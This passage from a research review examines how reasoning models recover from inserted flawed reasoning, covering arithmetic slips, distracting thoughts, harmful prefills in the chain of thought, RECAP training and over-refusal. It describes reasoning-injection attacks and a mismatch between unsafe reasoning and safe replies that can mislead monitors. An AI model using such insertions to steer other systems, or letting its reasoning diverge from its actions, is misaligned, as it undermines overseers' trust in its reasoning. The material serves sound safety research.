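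von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, give expressed doubt a central role in recovery. They interrupted nine reasoning models partway through their own correct reasoning with one of seven changes, including a wrong step, a false fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and a paraphrase of everything so far. They used only problems that every model could solve and sampled eight continuations each time. Most models reached the right answer in a majority of continuations on nearly every problem. Recovery had a price, since a wrong step lengthened the reasoning by 9% to 32% in eight of the nine models.

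In undisturbed reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. After most of the changes, the share jumped and then returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing removed much of the hedging, and the models continued in the more confident style, with only about 8% of the following sentences expressing doubt. It also reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change, although the content was the same.

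That suggests but doesn't show that doubt causes recovery. Paraphrasing changes the whole style of the reasoning, and in most models it also made the reasoning much shorter. Doubt was only slightly more common in continuations that succeeded. When von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" after a wrong step, the share of logic problems that the models mostly solved rose by less than one percentage point, though there was little room for improvement. Adding "Wait" after the start of an unrelated train of thought raised the share by 7 to 21 points.

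### Where the two accounts disagree

Phan and colleagues found that the R1 models almost never corrected the arithmetic slip in their written reasoning but still answered correctly more than half the time. This seems to conflict with the view that models recover by explicitly questioning the inserted text. The work behind that view also tested three of the same models, R1-8B, R1-14B and R1-32B.

Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Von Recum and colleagues judged recovery by the final answer, so they would also count a silent correction as a success. The inserted text differed too. They placed a wrong step after a stretch of the model's own reasoning, which was full of its usual hesitation. Phan and colleagues placed their text at the very start, in short, confident sentences written by GPT-5, which was told not to hint at an error. If a confident paraphrase suppresses doubt,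 a confident opening should do the same, so their setup may have made the models less likely to mention the error.

A model can also voice doubt without correcting the error. When Phan and colleagues added "Wait" after the slip in Janet's problem, R1-32B wrote that something didn't seem right, checked its work, and confirmed the wrong total of 20 dollars. The reply then gave the right total, 18, which came from working through the problem again. To separate the effects of voicing doubt and reworking the problem, an experiment could plant "3 + 4 = 6" in both a hesitant and a confident style, early and late in the reasoning, and record where the right total first appears.

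### What silent correction would mean for a harmful reply

With Janet's eggs, the user needs only the right total, so the wrong one in the reasoning does no harm. In a harmful reply, though, the harm is in the text already written. If the bookshop assistant names the murderer and then moves on to the shop's opening hours, it has stopped giving away the plot, but the customer already knows the ending. A spoken refusal wouldn't take the name back either. Unlike a silent change of subject, though, it would at least show the reader that the answer was a mistake, and a reset token would signal the software to delete it.

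The closer parallel is harmful text in reasoning that the user doesn't see. The assistant might finish its reasoning still planning to name the murderer, then reply that it doesn't reveal endings. The customer wouldn't learn the ending, but anyone monitoring the reasoning would raise a false alarm and learn that the reasoning is a poor guide to what the model does. The reasoning would also reveal the ending to any other program or curious user that could read it.

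There is little sign that models do this reliably. In the *Self-ReSET* experiments, before any recovery training, R1-8B gave a safe reply only 13% of the time after a complete trace of unsafe reasoning. The same model silently corrected 55% of the planted arithmetic slips. The two rates have different baselines, and this model's safety training may be weak. Still, there is reason to expect silent correction to be harder here, because a model that redoes 3 + 4 gets 7 without having to reject its earlier reasoning. A harmful request has no equivalent calculation, and a model that works through it again may comply again.

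Silent recovery would also be easy to miss in safety tests. A search for refusal phrases would have scored nearly all the replies that began with Kwon's promise of a poem as failures, although they contained no harmful instructions. Grading only for harm would not distinguish a reply that drifted off the subject from one that retracted its opening. A test that records both refusal phrases and harm could tell silent recovery from spoken recovery.

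## Unhelpful thoughts tested on problem-solving and on safety

The comparison of R1-8B's recovery from arithmetic slips with its recovery from unsafe reasoning used rates from two studies with different insertions. Yang and colleagues inserted both distracting and harmful thoughts into the same models. Few others have done this, though Peng and colleagues ran both kinds of test to evaluate a training method. Yang and colleagues mainly tested DeepSeek's distilled R1 models with 7, 8, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. Their problem-solving tests used 2,064 questions in mathematics, science and coding.

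### Four kinds of unhelpful thought

A "thought" here is a passage of reasoning, from a few sentences to a complete attempt at a problem. The examples in the table are invented and use the museum-ticket sum.

| Kind | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | Stock phrases with nothing about the problem | "Let me check that. Yes, this should be the answer." |
| Irrelevant | Reasoning about an unrelated question | An explanation of how plants make sugar |
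| Misdirecting | Reasoning about a slightly altered question | The total for 24 tickets at £9 each |
| Incorrect | An attempt at the right question that ends in a wrong answer | 24 × 7 = 158, so the total is £170 |

Yang and colleagues wrote 15 uninformative thoughts by hand. For irrelevant thoughts, they used R1 models' reasoning about other questions in the test, and for misdirecting thoughts, the models' reasoning about questions that another model had altered. For incorrect thoughts, they used failed attempts by a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model that they did not test. They also made shorter versions of the irrelevant and misdirecting thoughts, the shortest with only the first 10%.

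### Judging a thought and recovering from it

In the judging task, the model saw a question and a thought and judged whether the thought was useful. Accuracy was highest for uninformative thoughts, followed by irrelevant, misdirecting and incorrect ones. Accuracy generally rose with model size, and the large models were nearly perfect on irrelevant thoughts.

All the models did badly on incorrect thoughts, much worse than when they solved the same questions themselves. But they were told not to solve the question, which rules out the easiest way to check a sum. In a different test, von Recum and colleagues asked models to find the first mistake in a solution, and the 32-billion-parameter R1 model was right 89.4% of the time on multi-step arithmetic.

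In the recovery task, each model continued from an unhelpful thought inserted at the start of its own reasoning. Without an insertion, every model answered more than 70% of the questions correctly. Every kind of unhelpful thought lowered accuracy, and irrelevant, incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts lowered it most. In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy, a drop that would take a model from 80% to about 6%.

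The gap is widest for irrelevant thoughts, which the large models almost always identified but often failed to recover from. Yang and colleagues conclude that the ability to identify these thoughts doesn't transfer to recovering from them. But the tasks differ in several ways. In the judging task, the thought was in the user's message, and the models were told to judge whether it had solved the given question or a different one. In the recovery task, it was in the model's own turn, where we would also expect worse correction because of Tsui's blind spot, and nothing prompted the model to compare it with the question. The models can clearly make that comparison, but they may not make it while continuing the text.

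Yang and colleagues also read 60 attempts by the 70-billion-parameter model to recover from short irrelevant thoughts. In 16 of the 30 successes, the model noticed during its reasoning that it was working on the wrong question. In nine, it returned to the right question only in its reply, much like the silent corrections that Phan and colleagues found in arithmetic. The other five were lucky guesses.

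In 28 of the 30 failures, the model continued the inserted thought. In 29 of the 30, it stopped at least once to re-evaluate, but it was checking its work on the wrong question. This is like checking an explanation of photosynthesis when the user asked for the price of museum tickets.

### Why larger models did worse

After short irrelevant thoughts, the smallest R1 model was about 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Larger models also start from a higher accuracy, so they did worse on both the recovery rate and the recovery gap. The difference between sizes shrank as the thoughts got longer, and at full length all sizes did about equally badly. Two other model families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep, showed a similar pattern, so the pattern isn't just a result of the R1 series mixing Qwen-based and Llama-based models.

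Yang and colleagues attribute this to a stronger tendency in larger models to follow the given thought. A smaller model might also return to the question because it loses track of that thought more easily, not because it checks better. The researchers read only the largest model's attempts, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What explicit instructions achieved

Instructing models to look out for mistakes and re-evaluate changed accuracy by only −5 to +2 percentage points. Ending the inserted thought with "But wait, let me think again" added 15 to 34 points after incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts, but only 2 to 13 points after the others. Even with the larger gains, accuracy reached at most about half its original level, and larger models still did worse than smaller ones after short irrelevant thoughts.

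The size of the gain probably depends on what the model re-examines. Checking an incorrect attempt at the museum sum can reveal that 24 × 7 isn't 158, but checking an explanation of photosynthesis may only confirm that the explanation is right. "Wait" helped more after unrelated thoughts in the tests by von Recum and colleagues, where the models had already started on the right question and could return to it.

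The timing of an instruction also seems to matter. Yang and colleagues put theirs in the user's message, before the inserted thought. In the experiment by Jeon and colleagues, the new user turn that helped came after the failed reasoning. "Wait" worked no better than "turtle" inside the model's own turn. Jeon and colleagues' complete method uses a small trained network to choose where to cut the reasoning, then adds the instruction "Resolve this concisely." It raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 55.3% across four reasoning models and six mathematics benchmarks. The models had a fixed token limit, so some of the gain may come from finishing in time instead of correcting a mistake.

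### The safety test

In the safety test, the user asked a harmless question, and the inserted thought led towards a harmful reply to a different request. Yang and colleagues distinguished three outcomes: the model gave the harmful reply, refused, or answered the user's question. They counted both refusing and answering as robust, but only answering as undistracted, because the model had no reason to refuse a harmless question.

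In all three families, the smallest model was the most robust and the least distracted. The larger models gave harmful replies more often. This broadly matches the problem-solving results, where the smallest models also recovered best from short irrelevant thoughts.

The match is weaker evidence for a shared recovery mechanism than it looks, because the two tests are so similar. In both, a short passage distracts the model from the user's question, and the model can succeed by returning to that question. It doesn't need to recognise a harmful passage as harmful. By contrast, a harmful prefill usually follows a harmful request, so the model has to refuse the request rather than return to it.

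When the harmful request was in the user's message instead, the order reversed, and larger R1 models were more robust. Larger models were therefore better at refusing a harmful request from the user and at judging thoughts, but worse at recovering from a short distracting thought. This fits the third hypothesis, that models have a common tendency to continue bad text but separate mechanisms for recovering from it. An explanation based on a single mechanism for recognising and correcting bad text would also have to account for why size helps when the harmful request is in the user's message but hurts when it is in the model's thoughts.

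A simple control would replace the harmful request in the inserted thought with a harmless one, such as a request for a recipe, and keep everything else the same. If the models still ranked in the same order by how much the thought distracted them, the safety result would mostly reflect a tendency to follow inserted text. A different order would suggest that the harmful content matters too.

A later benchmark, from *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026), measures something close to this tendency without harm or planted errors. Models received a task, such as translating a document, with three stray instructions in the text, such as a leftover note about formatting. A reply passed only if it completed the task, kept the right format and ignored all three stray instructions. Without written reasoning, the pass rate in the Qwen3 family fell from 66.0% for the 0.6-billion-parameter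 model to 37.6% for the 235-billion-parameter one. Reasoning lowered the scores of the smaller models but raised those of the three that use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token.

This makes it more plausible that a general tendency to follow text can grow with model size. But the stray instructions were in material supplied to the model, not in its own reasoning, and acting on an instruction differs from continuing a thought. A small model might also be counted as robust here because it failed to detect a faint instruction.

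### Whether the results hold for later models

The strongest support for the size effect comes from the recovery rates after Li and Goyal inserted off-topic passages. These rates are for questions that every tested model reliably solved unaided.

| Recovery rate (%) | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 98.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.9 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.8 | 46.8 |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 60.6 | 40.6 |
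| R1-Qwen-7B | 73.5 | 54.5 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 69.8 | 40.7 |

Recovery falls steadily as these Qwen3 models get larger, but not in the R1 models, where the smallest does worst or ties for worst. Differences in training may explain part of the Qwen3 result, since Qwen3's developers trained the 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning and the two smaller ones on the outputs of larger models.

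Von Recum and colleagues concluded the opposite, that larger models recover better. Much of the conflict may come from which models each study included. In von Recum and colleagues' tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model recovered least, while the others were fairly similar. The smallest model Yang and colleagues tested had 7 billion parameters. Both findings could be true of the R1 series if recovery improves up to a few billion parameters and then levels off or declines, as in the table.

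The position of the inserted thought also differed. Von Recum and colleagues, who inserted theirs partway through, criticise the earlier set-up as less realistic because it uses none of the model's own reasoning. Li and Goyal found that inserting the thought at the very start does the most damage. When they kept the model's own first paragraph, which usually restates the question, average recovery rose above 83.5% in 13 of their 15 models. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) also found that errors in the first step of reasoning disproportionately affect the answer in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models. The large losses Yang and colleagues measured are therefore probably close to a worst case.

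Larger models clearly cope better with planted arithmetic errors. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models altered partial solutions to school word problems, using 100 problems for each kind of alteration. A wrong sum lowered accuracy by 58 percentage points in Ministral 3B and 35 points in Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 7 in GPT 5.2 and not at all in Claude Sonnet 4.5. With each tenfold increase in size, the share of its accuracy that a model kept after a wrong sum rose by about 0.19. The rise was only 0.006 for redundant remarks added to a correct solution, because even small models lost almost no accuracy there. These increases are approximate because Aravindan and Kejriwal had to estimate the sizes of the closed models.

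The published replies refer to "the partial solution" or "the information provided", which suggests that the error was in the user's message. So the test may measure how well these models correct someone else's working, which was the easier condition in Tsui's experiments. The test also doesn't contradict the finding about irrelevant thoughts, since Yang and colleagues reported the unfavourable effect of model size for irrelevant and misdirecting thoughts, not for incorrect ones.

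On safety, Struppek and colleagues compared five groups of open-weight models and found that larger models were no less vulnerable to harmful prefills. In one group, Qwen3-2507 Thinking, the larger models were more vulnerable. Most models were so vulnerable that any effect of size would be hard to see.

Whether larger models recover worse therefore depends on what the inserted text contains, where it comes and which models are compared. The gap between how well models judge inserted text and how well they recover from it seems more likely to persist, because experiments on other models with long harmful prefills and planted errors found similar gaps. How large this gap is in the strongest current models is unknown, and outside researchers can't easily measure it where developers block edits to the model's reasoning.

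## Training on unsafe and over-cautious reasoning, and what it does for mathematics

Models often continue reasoning that they can recognise as bad, and telling them to look out for mistakes barely changes this. Peng and colleagues tried training instead, using a method they call RECAP. They inserted unsafe reasoning after harmful requests and over-cautious reasoning after harmless ones, and rewarded the model when its final reply was good anyway. Three fifths of the training prompts were mathematics problems, with no reasoning inserted. The study therefore measures how this training affects ordinary mathematical ability, not the ability to recover from a mathematical mistake.

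### What a weak model's reasoning does to stronger models

Before any training, Peng and colleagues took the first 200 words of reasoning from R1-1.5B, the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled R1 models, and had larger models continue it. They tested safety on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, with GPT-4o judging the replies, and mathematics on MATH500.

| Without insertion → after R1-1.5B's opening | Safe replies (%) | Correct answers (%) |
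|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 35.94 → 20.77 | 85.20 → 82.60 |
| R1-8B | 57.83 → 45.05 | 81.00 → 80.00 |
| R1-14B | 67.75 → 47.59 | 86.40 → 82.60 |
| R1-32B | 72.20 → 35.14 | 89.80 → 82.80 |

R1-32B lost 37 points on safety and 7 on mathematics, but it would be misleading to conclude that unsafe reasoning is about five times as damaging as wrong mathematics. On its own, R1-1.5B gives unsafe replies to about 86% of the harmful requests and wrong answers to only about 22% of the mathematics problems. So in most of the mathematics runs, R1-32B was continuing a solution that had led R1-1.5B to the right answer, and it probably had nothing to recover from.

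The published scores allow a rough correction, which is not in the paper. If only flawed openings do any damage, then

$$\text{drop after a flawed opening} \approx \frac{\text{overall drop}}{\text{share of openings that are flawed}}.$$

For R1-32B this gives $37.06 / 0.860 \approx 43$ percentage points on safety and $7.00 / 0.222 \approx 32$ on mathematics, so most of the apparent difference between the two disappears.

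The estimate also assumes that flawed openings are spread evenly across easy and hard items. In mathematics that is almost certainly false, because the problems R1-1.5B gets wrong are mostly hard ones, including many that R1-32B also gets wrong. If R1-1.5B fails on every item that R1-32B fails on, then among the items with flawed openings, R1-32B would normally succeed on only 68% of the harmful requests and 54% of the mathematics problems. Measured from those lower baselines, it would lose 64% of its safe replies and 58% of its correct answers.

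Another assumption is that any attempt that ended badly had already gone wrong within its first 200 words. An unsafe plan probably shows early, but a mathematical solution may go wrong much later. If only half of the wrong solutions contained their mistake by then, the mathematics estimate would double from 32 to 63 points. The original estimate also has a sampling error of about 19 points either way. So these data don't show that unsafe reasoning is harder to escape than wrong mathematics, and they are too imprecise to show that the two are equally hard.

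R1-32B's score fell the most on both tests, followed by R1-14B, R1-7B and R1-8B. Among the Qwen-based models (all but R1-8B), larger models lost more, much as Yang and colleagues found when they inserted short irrelevant thoughts. A model with a higher starting score has more to lose, but R1-32B also ended with a lower safety score than R1-14B and R1-8B. This pattern suggests that the models share a tendency to continue the inserted text, though the evidence comes from only four models.

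Better openings raised scores. When R1-1.5B started from R1-32B's first 200 words, its safety score rose from 14.01% to 51.12% and its mathematics score rose from 77.8% to 91.2%, which is higher than R1-32B's own 89.8%. R1-32B itself reached 92.4% when it continued its own openings, although doing so should not change a model's score on average. Differences of two or three points in these mathematics results may therefore have nothing to do with the quality of the opening.

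Openings affected caution in the same way. R1-32B answered 97.2% of XSTest's harmless requests, but only 88.0% after an opening from the more cautious Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B's answer rate rose from 84.0% to 93.2% after openings from R1-32B.

### Rewarding a good reply after bad reasoning

RECAP trains models on counter-aligned prefills, which are inserted reasoning that points away from the rewarded reply. For harmful requests, Peng and colleagues sampled five pieces of reasoning from R1-7B, kept one that a guard model labelled unsafe, and cut it after 500 words. If the guard labelled all five safe, they kept the one it scored as least likely to be safe. For harmless requests, they first fine-tuned R1-7B on safety examples until it refused too often, then used its reasoning.

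Suppose a customer asks the bookshop assistant which murder mysteries are in stock. An over-cautious prefill might include the claim that any question about murder is dangerous. To earn the reward, the assistant has to reject that claim and list the books. If the customer instead asks who the murderer is, the prefill would contain a plan to reveal the name, and the assistant has to abandon it. The assistant can't earn a high reward by refusing everything, because it has to answer the first question.

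The training uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO. For each prompt $x$, the model writes $G = 16$ continuations, and each one gets a reward $R_i$ based only on its final reply. The advantage of a continuation is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

If four of the 16 continuations are safe and score 1 while the rest score 0, the safe ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the others have one of −0.58. Training then adjusts the model to increase

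$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i (|o_i| - \ell)} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \sum_{t=\ell+1}^{|o_i|} \min\!\Big(r_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\, 0.8,\, 1.28)\,\hat{A}_i\Big)\right].$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the length of the whole output, $\ell$ is the number of inserted tokens, and $r_{i,t}$ is the probability that the updated model gives token $t$ divided by the probability that the old model gave it. Clipping this ratio limits how much one update can change the model. The inner sum starts at $\ell + 1$, the first token the model wrote itself, so training doesn't reward or penalise it for the inserted tokens. For a prompt with no insertion, $\ell$ is 0.

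The safety recovery examples of Qi and colleagues also used harmful text only as context, but they included the refusal that the model had to learn. RECAP supplies no correct continuation, so the model must sometimes produce one itself for training to have anything to reward.

DAPO also discards any prompt on which all 16 continuations score zero or all score well, because the group then contains nothing to learn from. This may explain part of RECAP's effect. A model that already refuses a plain harmful request every time learns nothing more from it, but the same request with unsafe reasoning inserted may produce both safe and unsafe replies.

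The training set had 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that tend to provoke refusals, and 3,000 mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH. Half of the harmful and harmless requests, or about one in five prompts overall, had a counter-aligned prefill.

### Results against the same training without prefills

Peng and colleagues trained comparison models on the same prompts with the same rewards but without prefills. Each cell in the following table gives the score before training, after training without prefills, and after training with them.

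| Score (%) | R1-8B | R1-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, StrongREJECT | 57.83 / 96.81 / 99.68 | 68.69 / 99.04 / 99.04 |
| Safe, StrongREJECT with unsafe reasoning inserted | 45.05 / 79.23 / 98.70 | 49.20 / 80.51 / 98.08 |
| Safe, WildJailbreak | 24.40 / 72.90 / 88.75 | 34.40 / 77.60 / 91.65 |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 90.40 / 78.00 / 91.87 | 96.00 / 96.80 / 96.80 |
| Correct, MATH500 | 81.00 / 82.20 / 83.60 | 86.40 / 88.80 / 90.00 |
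| Correct, GSM8K | 90.32 / 93.71 / 93.72 | 95.20 / 97.19 / 97.77 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made both models refuse nearly all plain harmful requests, but about one reply in five was still unsafe after inserted reasoning. Adding prefills to the training reduced that to one or two in a hundred. The inserted test reasoning came from R1-1.5B and the training prefills from R1-7B, so the improvement doesn't depend on using the same source for both, though the two sources are closely related. The improvement on WildJailbreak, where nothing is inserted, suggests that the training also helps when a disguised request leads the model to produce unsafe reasoning itself. Human annotators who rated 250 replies from the two safety benchmarks found a similar difference, with 82.0% safe after training without prefills and 92.8% after training with them.

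The benefit for harmless requests is less certain. R1-8B's XSTest score rose from 78.00% to 91.87% when training included prefills. But in separate runs without the mathematics problems, the comparison model scored 90.4% and 92.0% with no prefills. The low score of 78.00% may therefore be due to the mixture of tasks or to that particular run. To find out what the over-cautious prefills contribute, an experiment would need to remove them and keep the unsafe ones.

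The models also kept recovering when the experimenters inserted the unsafe reasoning again after a response. After three rounds, 97.44% of the RECAP model's replies were safe, down from 98.72% after one. For the comparison model, the share fell from 79.23% to 69.65%. When unsafe text filled the entire reasoning block, so that the model had to reply at once, R1-8B gave safe replies 98.08% of the time after RECAP and 70.29% after the comparison training.

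Other researchers' versions of RECAP had weaker results, so its near-perfect recovery on StrongREJECT may not extend to other tests. The *Self-ReSET* experiments used one version for comparison, trained on different requests and without mathematics. On WildJailbreak, adding the prefills raised the share of safe replies by 4.4 points for R1-7B and 5.2 for R1-8B, but lowered it by 2.6 for Qwen3-8B. After a complete trace of unsafe reasoning, the RECAP version of R1-8B gave a safe reply 40.7% of the time, compared with the 98.08% that Peng and colleagues measured on StrongREJECT. *Self-ReSET* took its test reasoning from failed attempts at disguised requests, which are presumably harder to recover from than StrongREJECT's plain requests. It also scored replies with a different judge.

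### Compared with a reset token

Peng and colleagues also trained R1-8B to discard an unsafe reply with the reset token of Zhang, Chi and colleagues.

| R1-8B (%) | Reinforcement learning, no prefills | Reset token | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, StrongREJECT | 96.81 | 84.44 | 99.68 |
| Safe, unsafe reasoning inserted | 79.23 | 67.51 | 98.70 |
| Safe, WildJailbreak | 72.90 | 74.00 | 88.75 |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 78.00 | 75.00 | 91.87 |
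| Correct, MATH500 | 82.20 | 82.20 | 83.60 |
| Correct, GSM8K | 90.23 for the reset token; 93.71 for the other two | | |

RECAP did best on every safety test, and the reset token did worse than plain reinforcement learning after inserted reasoning. Jianfeng Chi worked on both methods, so the reset token was probably implemented carefully. But the two methods differ in how the model is trained as well as in how it recovers. The reset-token model was trained on fixed examples and preference pairs, while the RECAP model was trained with rewards on its own continuations. Sel and colleagues have shown that reinforcement learning can also teach a model to retract text. Training the reset token that way, on the same prompts, would test whether recovering within the reasoning is better than starting again.

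A model that has learned to discard an unsafe reply also may not apply the same habit to hundreds of words of unsafe planning.

### How many prefills, how long and from where

Peng and colleagues varied three features of the prefills, using R1-8B and only the 2,000 safety and overrefusal prompts. In these runs they inserted reasoning only after harmful requests.

| | Safe, unsafe reasoning inserted (%) | Safe, WildJailbreak (%) | Harmless answered, XSTest (%) |
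|---|---|---|---|
| No prefills | 87.54 | 69.15 | 90.40 |
| 25% of harmful requests | 95.21 | 67.15 | 96.00 |
| 50% | 96.46 | 79.25 | 92.00 |
| 75% | 96.81 | 85.79 | 91.16 |
| 100% | 97.44 | 80.40 | 89.80 |
| 100 words long | 92.97 | 73.85 | 92.40 |
| 300 words | 96.81 | 79.45 | 92.00 |
| 500 words | 98.39 | 83.71 | 91.20 |
| 700 words | 97.12 | 80.55 | 86.80 |

Recovery from inserted reasoning kept improving as the share of prefilled requests in training rose to 100%. Safety on WildJailbreak peaked at a 75% share and then fell. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model trained only to continue inserted reasoning never learns to start safely on its own. That may be true for disguised requests, but the model trained at 100% still gave safe replies to 98.72% of the plain requests in StrongREJECT. Peng and colleagues chose 50% as the best balance between safety and helpfulness.

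Longer prefills helped up to 500 words, but at 700 words the model began to refuse more harmless requests. Very long prefills may also leave fewer usable examples, because DAPO discards a prompt when every continuation fails.

Small differences in these results may be due to chance. Another run without prefills scored 82.42% and 63.40% on the two safety tests, each more than five points below the first row of the table. The effect of the source is too large for chance to explain. Peng and colleagues trained one model with unsafe prefills and another with safe ones, which pointed towards the reply that would earn the reward.

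| Prefills used in training | Safe, StrongREJECT (%) | Safe, unsafe reasoning inserted (%) | Safe, WildJailbreak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reasoning | 98.05 | 96.81 | 89.50 |
| None | 97.44 | 82.42 | 63.40 |
| Safe reasoning | 71.88 | 57.83 | 33.85 |

Training with safe prefills worked much worse than training with no prefills. The model could earn the reward just by continuing the safe reasoning, so it got little practice producing such reasoning itself. Similarly, in mathematics, starting a model from the first half of a correct solution may teach it to finish solutions, but it wouldn't teach it to notice an error such as 24 × 7 = 158.

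Fine-tuning can also teach a model to correct errors in both directions. The training set in *AdvChain* (2025) contains examples of reasoning that goes wrong and is then corrected. In 800 of them the reasoning drifts towards a harmful reply, and in 200 it drifts towards an unnecessary refusal. Here the model learns from written corrections instead of finding its own.

### Safe replies after unsafe reasoning

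The reward in RECAP depends only on the final reply, so a model could learn to reply safely without correcting its reasoning. Peng and colleagues found that reflection, where the reasoning revises an earlier claim or identifies something as unsafe, also became more common. Using GPT-4o to detect it, they found reflection in 83.4% of R1-14B's traces after RECAP and 59.7% after the comparison training when unsafe reasoning was inserted. On WildJailbreak, the shares were 74.2% and 43.9%.

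Of the traces with reflection, 31.1% had their first reflection in the first quarter of the generated text, 32.1% in the second, 24.8% in the third and 12.0% in the last. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that the models don't just detect the boundary of the insertion. It is fairly good evidence, but the distances are short. R1-14B generated only about 200 tokens of reasoning on this test, so if the positions come from that model, most first reflections came within about 100 tokens of the boundary. The higher rate on WildJailbreak is stronger evidence, because there is no boundary to detect there.

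Reflection can't account for every recovery. R1-14B gave safe replies 98.08% of the time after inserted reasoning, so at least 14% of its replies were safe without any reflection that GPT-4o recognised. The model also scored high when unsafe text filled the whole reasoning block, which shows that it can recover in the reply alone.

Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues examined this gap in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). They trained their own RECAP versions of R1-14B and of a newer DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B. A judge model then checked whether any sentence in the reasoning both recognised the harm and used that recognition to refuse, stop or redirect.

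| After unsafe reasoning was inserted (%) | Newer 8B model: safe reply | Newer 8B model: harm recognised in reasoning | R1-14B: safe reply | R1-14B: harm recognised in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87.86 | 53.40 | 53.67 | 32.90 |
| RECAP | 99.40 | 57.80 | 99.04 | 70.90 |
| Reward for reasoning as well | 97.44 | 75.10 | 95.85 | 77.00 |

For the newer model, RECAP raised the share of safe replies by 11.5 points but the share of traces that recognised the harm by only 4.4 points. At least 41% of the model's replies were safe even though nothing in the reasoning met the judge's standard. Some of those traces may have been harmless. When Zhou and colleagues also counted harmless traces as safe, the reasoning and the reply still disagreed in 29% of cases, nearly all of them unsafe reasoning followed by a safe reply.

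This is the safety counterpart of silent correction in arithmetic, and it is more common than R1-8B's low recovery rate in the *Self-ReSET* tests suggested. Zhou and colleagues call it "deceptive safety alignment", but their evidence doesn't show deception. They measured a mismatch between two pieces of text, which can occur without the model hiding anything.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the models' activations just before the reasoning and just before the reply. Activations for harmful and harmless prompts were much further apart just before the reply. In R1-14B, the distance between the two groups' averages rose from 8.5 to 59.1 on a two-dimensional map of the activations. They infer that rewarding only the reply concentrates the safety decision there. The start of the reply does seem to matter, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that refusals returned when they re-inserted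 the start of the model's turn. But the model has also processed its own reasoning about each request before it starts the reply, so we would expect the two groups to be further apart at that point under any training method.

Their remedy adds a reward for recognising the harm early. If the first sentence that does so comes after $k$ of the $N$ sentences in the reasoning, the total reward for a harmful request is

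$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{reasoning}}\Big(1 - \frac{k}{N}\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{reply}},$$

where $R_{\text{reasoning}}$ and $R_{\text{reply}}$ are safety scores between 0 and 1. A model that recognises the harm after five of 20 sentences keeps three quarters of the reasoning reward, and one that never recognises it keeps none. This made the reasoning safer but slightly lowered the share of safe replies, as the last row of the table shows. The two kinds of recovery can therefore move in opposite directions, even within safety.

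### Better mathematics is not recovery from wrong mathematics

In the main results, RECAP's mathematics scores are equal to or slightly above those of the comparison training. On MATH500, the advantage is 1.4 points for R1-8B and 1.2 for R1-14B. No mathematics problem had inserted text, so practice in escaping unsafe reasoning may have made the models better at catching their own mathematical mistakes, though the scores alone don't establish this.

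The effect is small. Peng and colleagues repeated the mathematics comparison with three random seeds. R1-8B averaged 83.07% on MATH500 without prefills and 84.33% with them, with standard deviations of about 0.7 points. With three runs of each kind, a difference this small could easily be chance. R1-8B also improved by 1.8 points when the experimenters used a simpler safety reward and again when they used GRPO, so a small real gain is plausible. On GSM8K, the three-seed averages were 93.49% without prefills and 93.50% with them.

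The largest gap was on the 2024 AIME, where R1-8B, given 16 attempts at each problem, solved 64.45% after training without prefills and 72.22% after training with them. But it had solved 71.11% before any training, so most of the gap arose because training without prefills made the model worse. R1-14B averaged 85.56% with either kind of training. Peng and colleagues say they don't claim a direct causal mechanism for the improvements.

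The models also don't seem to check their work more in mathematics. Von Recum and colleagues found that recovering from a wrong step usually made the reasoning longer. After RECAP, R1-14B's reasoning was longer than the comparison model's on most of the safety and overrefusal tests, but 6% shorter on MATH500 and 20% shorter on GSM8K. Shorter reasoning could still contain better checks, so this is only weak evidence against a general habit of correcting errors.

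The paper's worked example doesn't show recovery either, because the RECAP model makes no mistake that it would need to correct. The problem is to count the ways five Democrats, five Republicans and one Independent can sit around a table with the members of each party together. The RECAP model uses the right formula, 2 × 5! × 5!, and gets 28,800. The comparison model multiplies by an extra 5! and gets 3,456,000. It then rechecks its answer and lists the correct factors for the seating within each party, but still confirms the wrong total.

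If learning to escape unsafe reasoning builds a general skill that helps with mathematics, some of the gain should remain when the training contains no mathematics. The RECAP versions in *Self-ReSET* were trained without mathematics, so they provide a test. Each table cell gives, in order, accuracy before training, after reinforcement learning without prefills, and after RECAP.

| No mathematics in training (%) | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
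|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 91.0 / 91.2 / 91.0 | 51.9 / 50.2 / 52.1 | 37.5 / 34.2 / 35.0 |
| R1-8B | 87.0 / 87.5 / 88.1 | 44.4 / 46.5 / 43.5 | 24.6 / 25.0 / 24.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6 / 91.7 / 91.8 | 60.0 / 60.0 / 62.1 | 47.7 / 46.3 / 46.5 |

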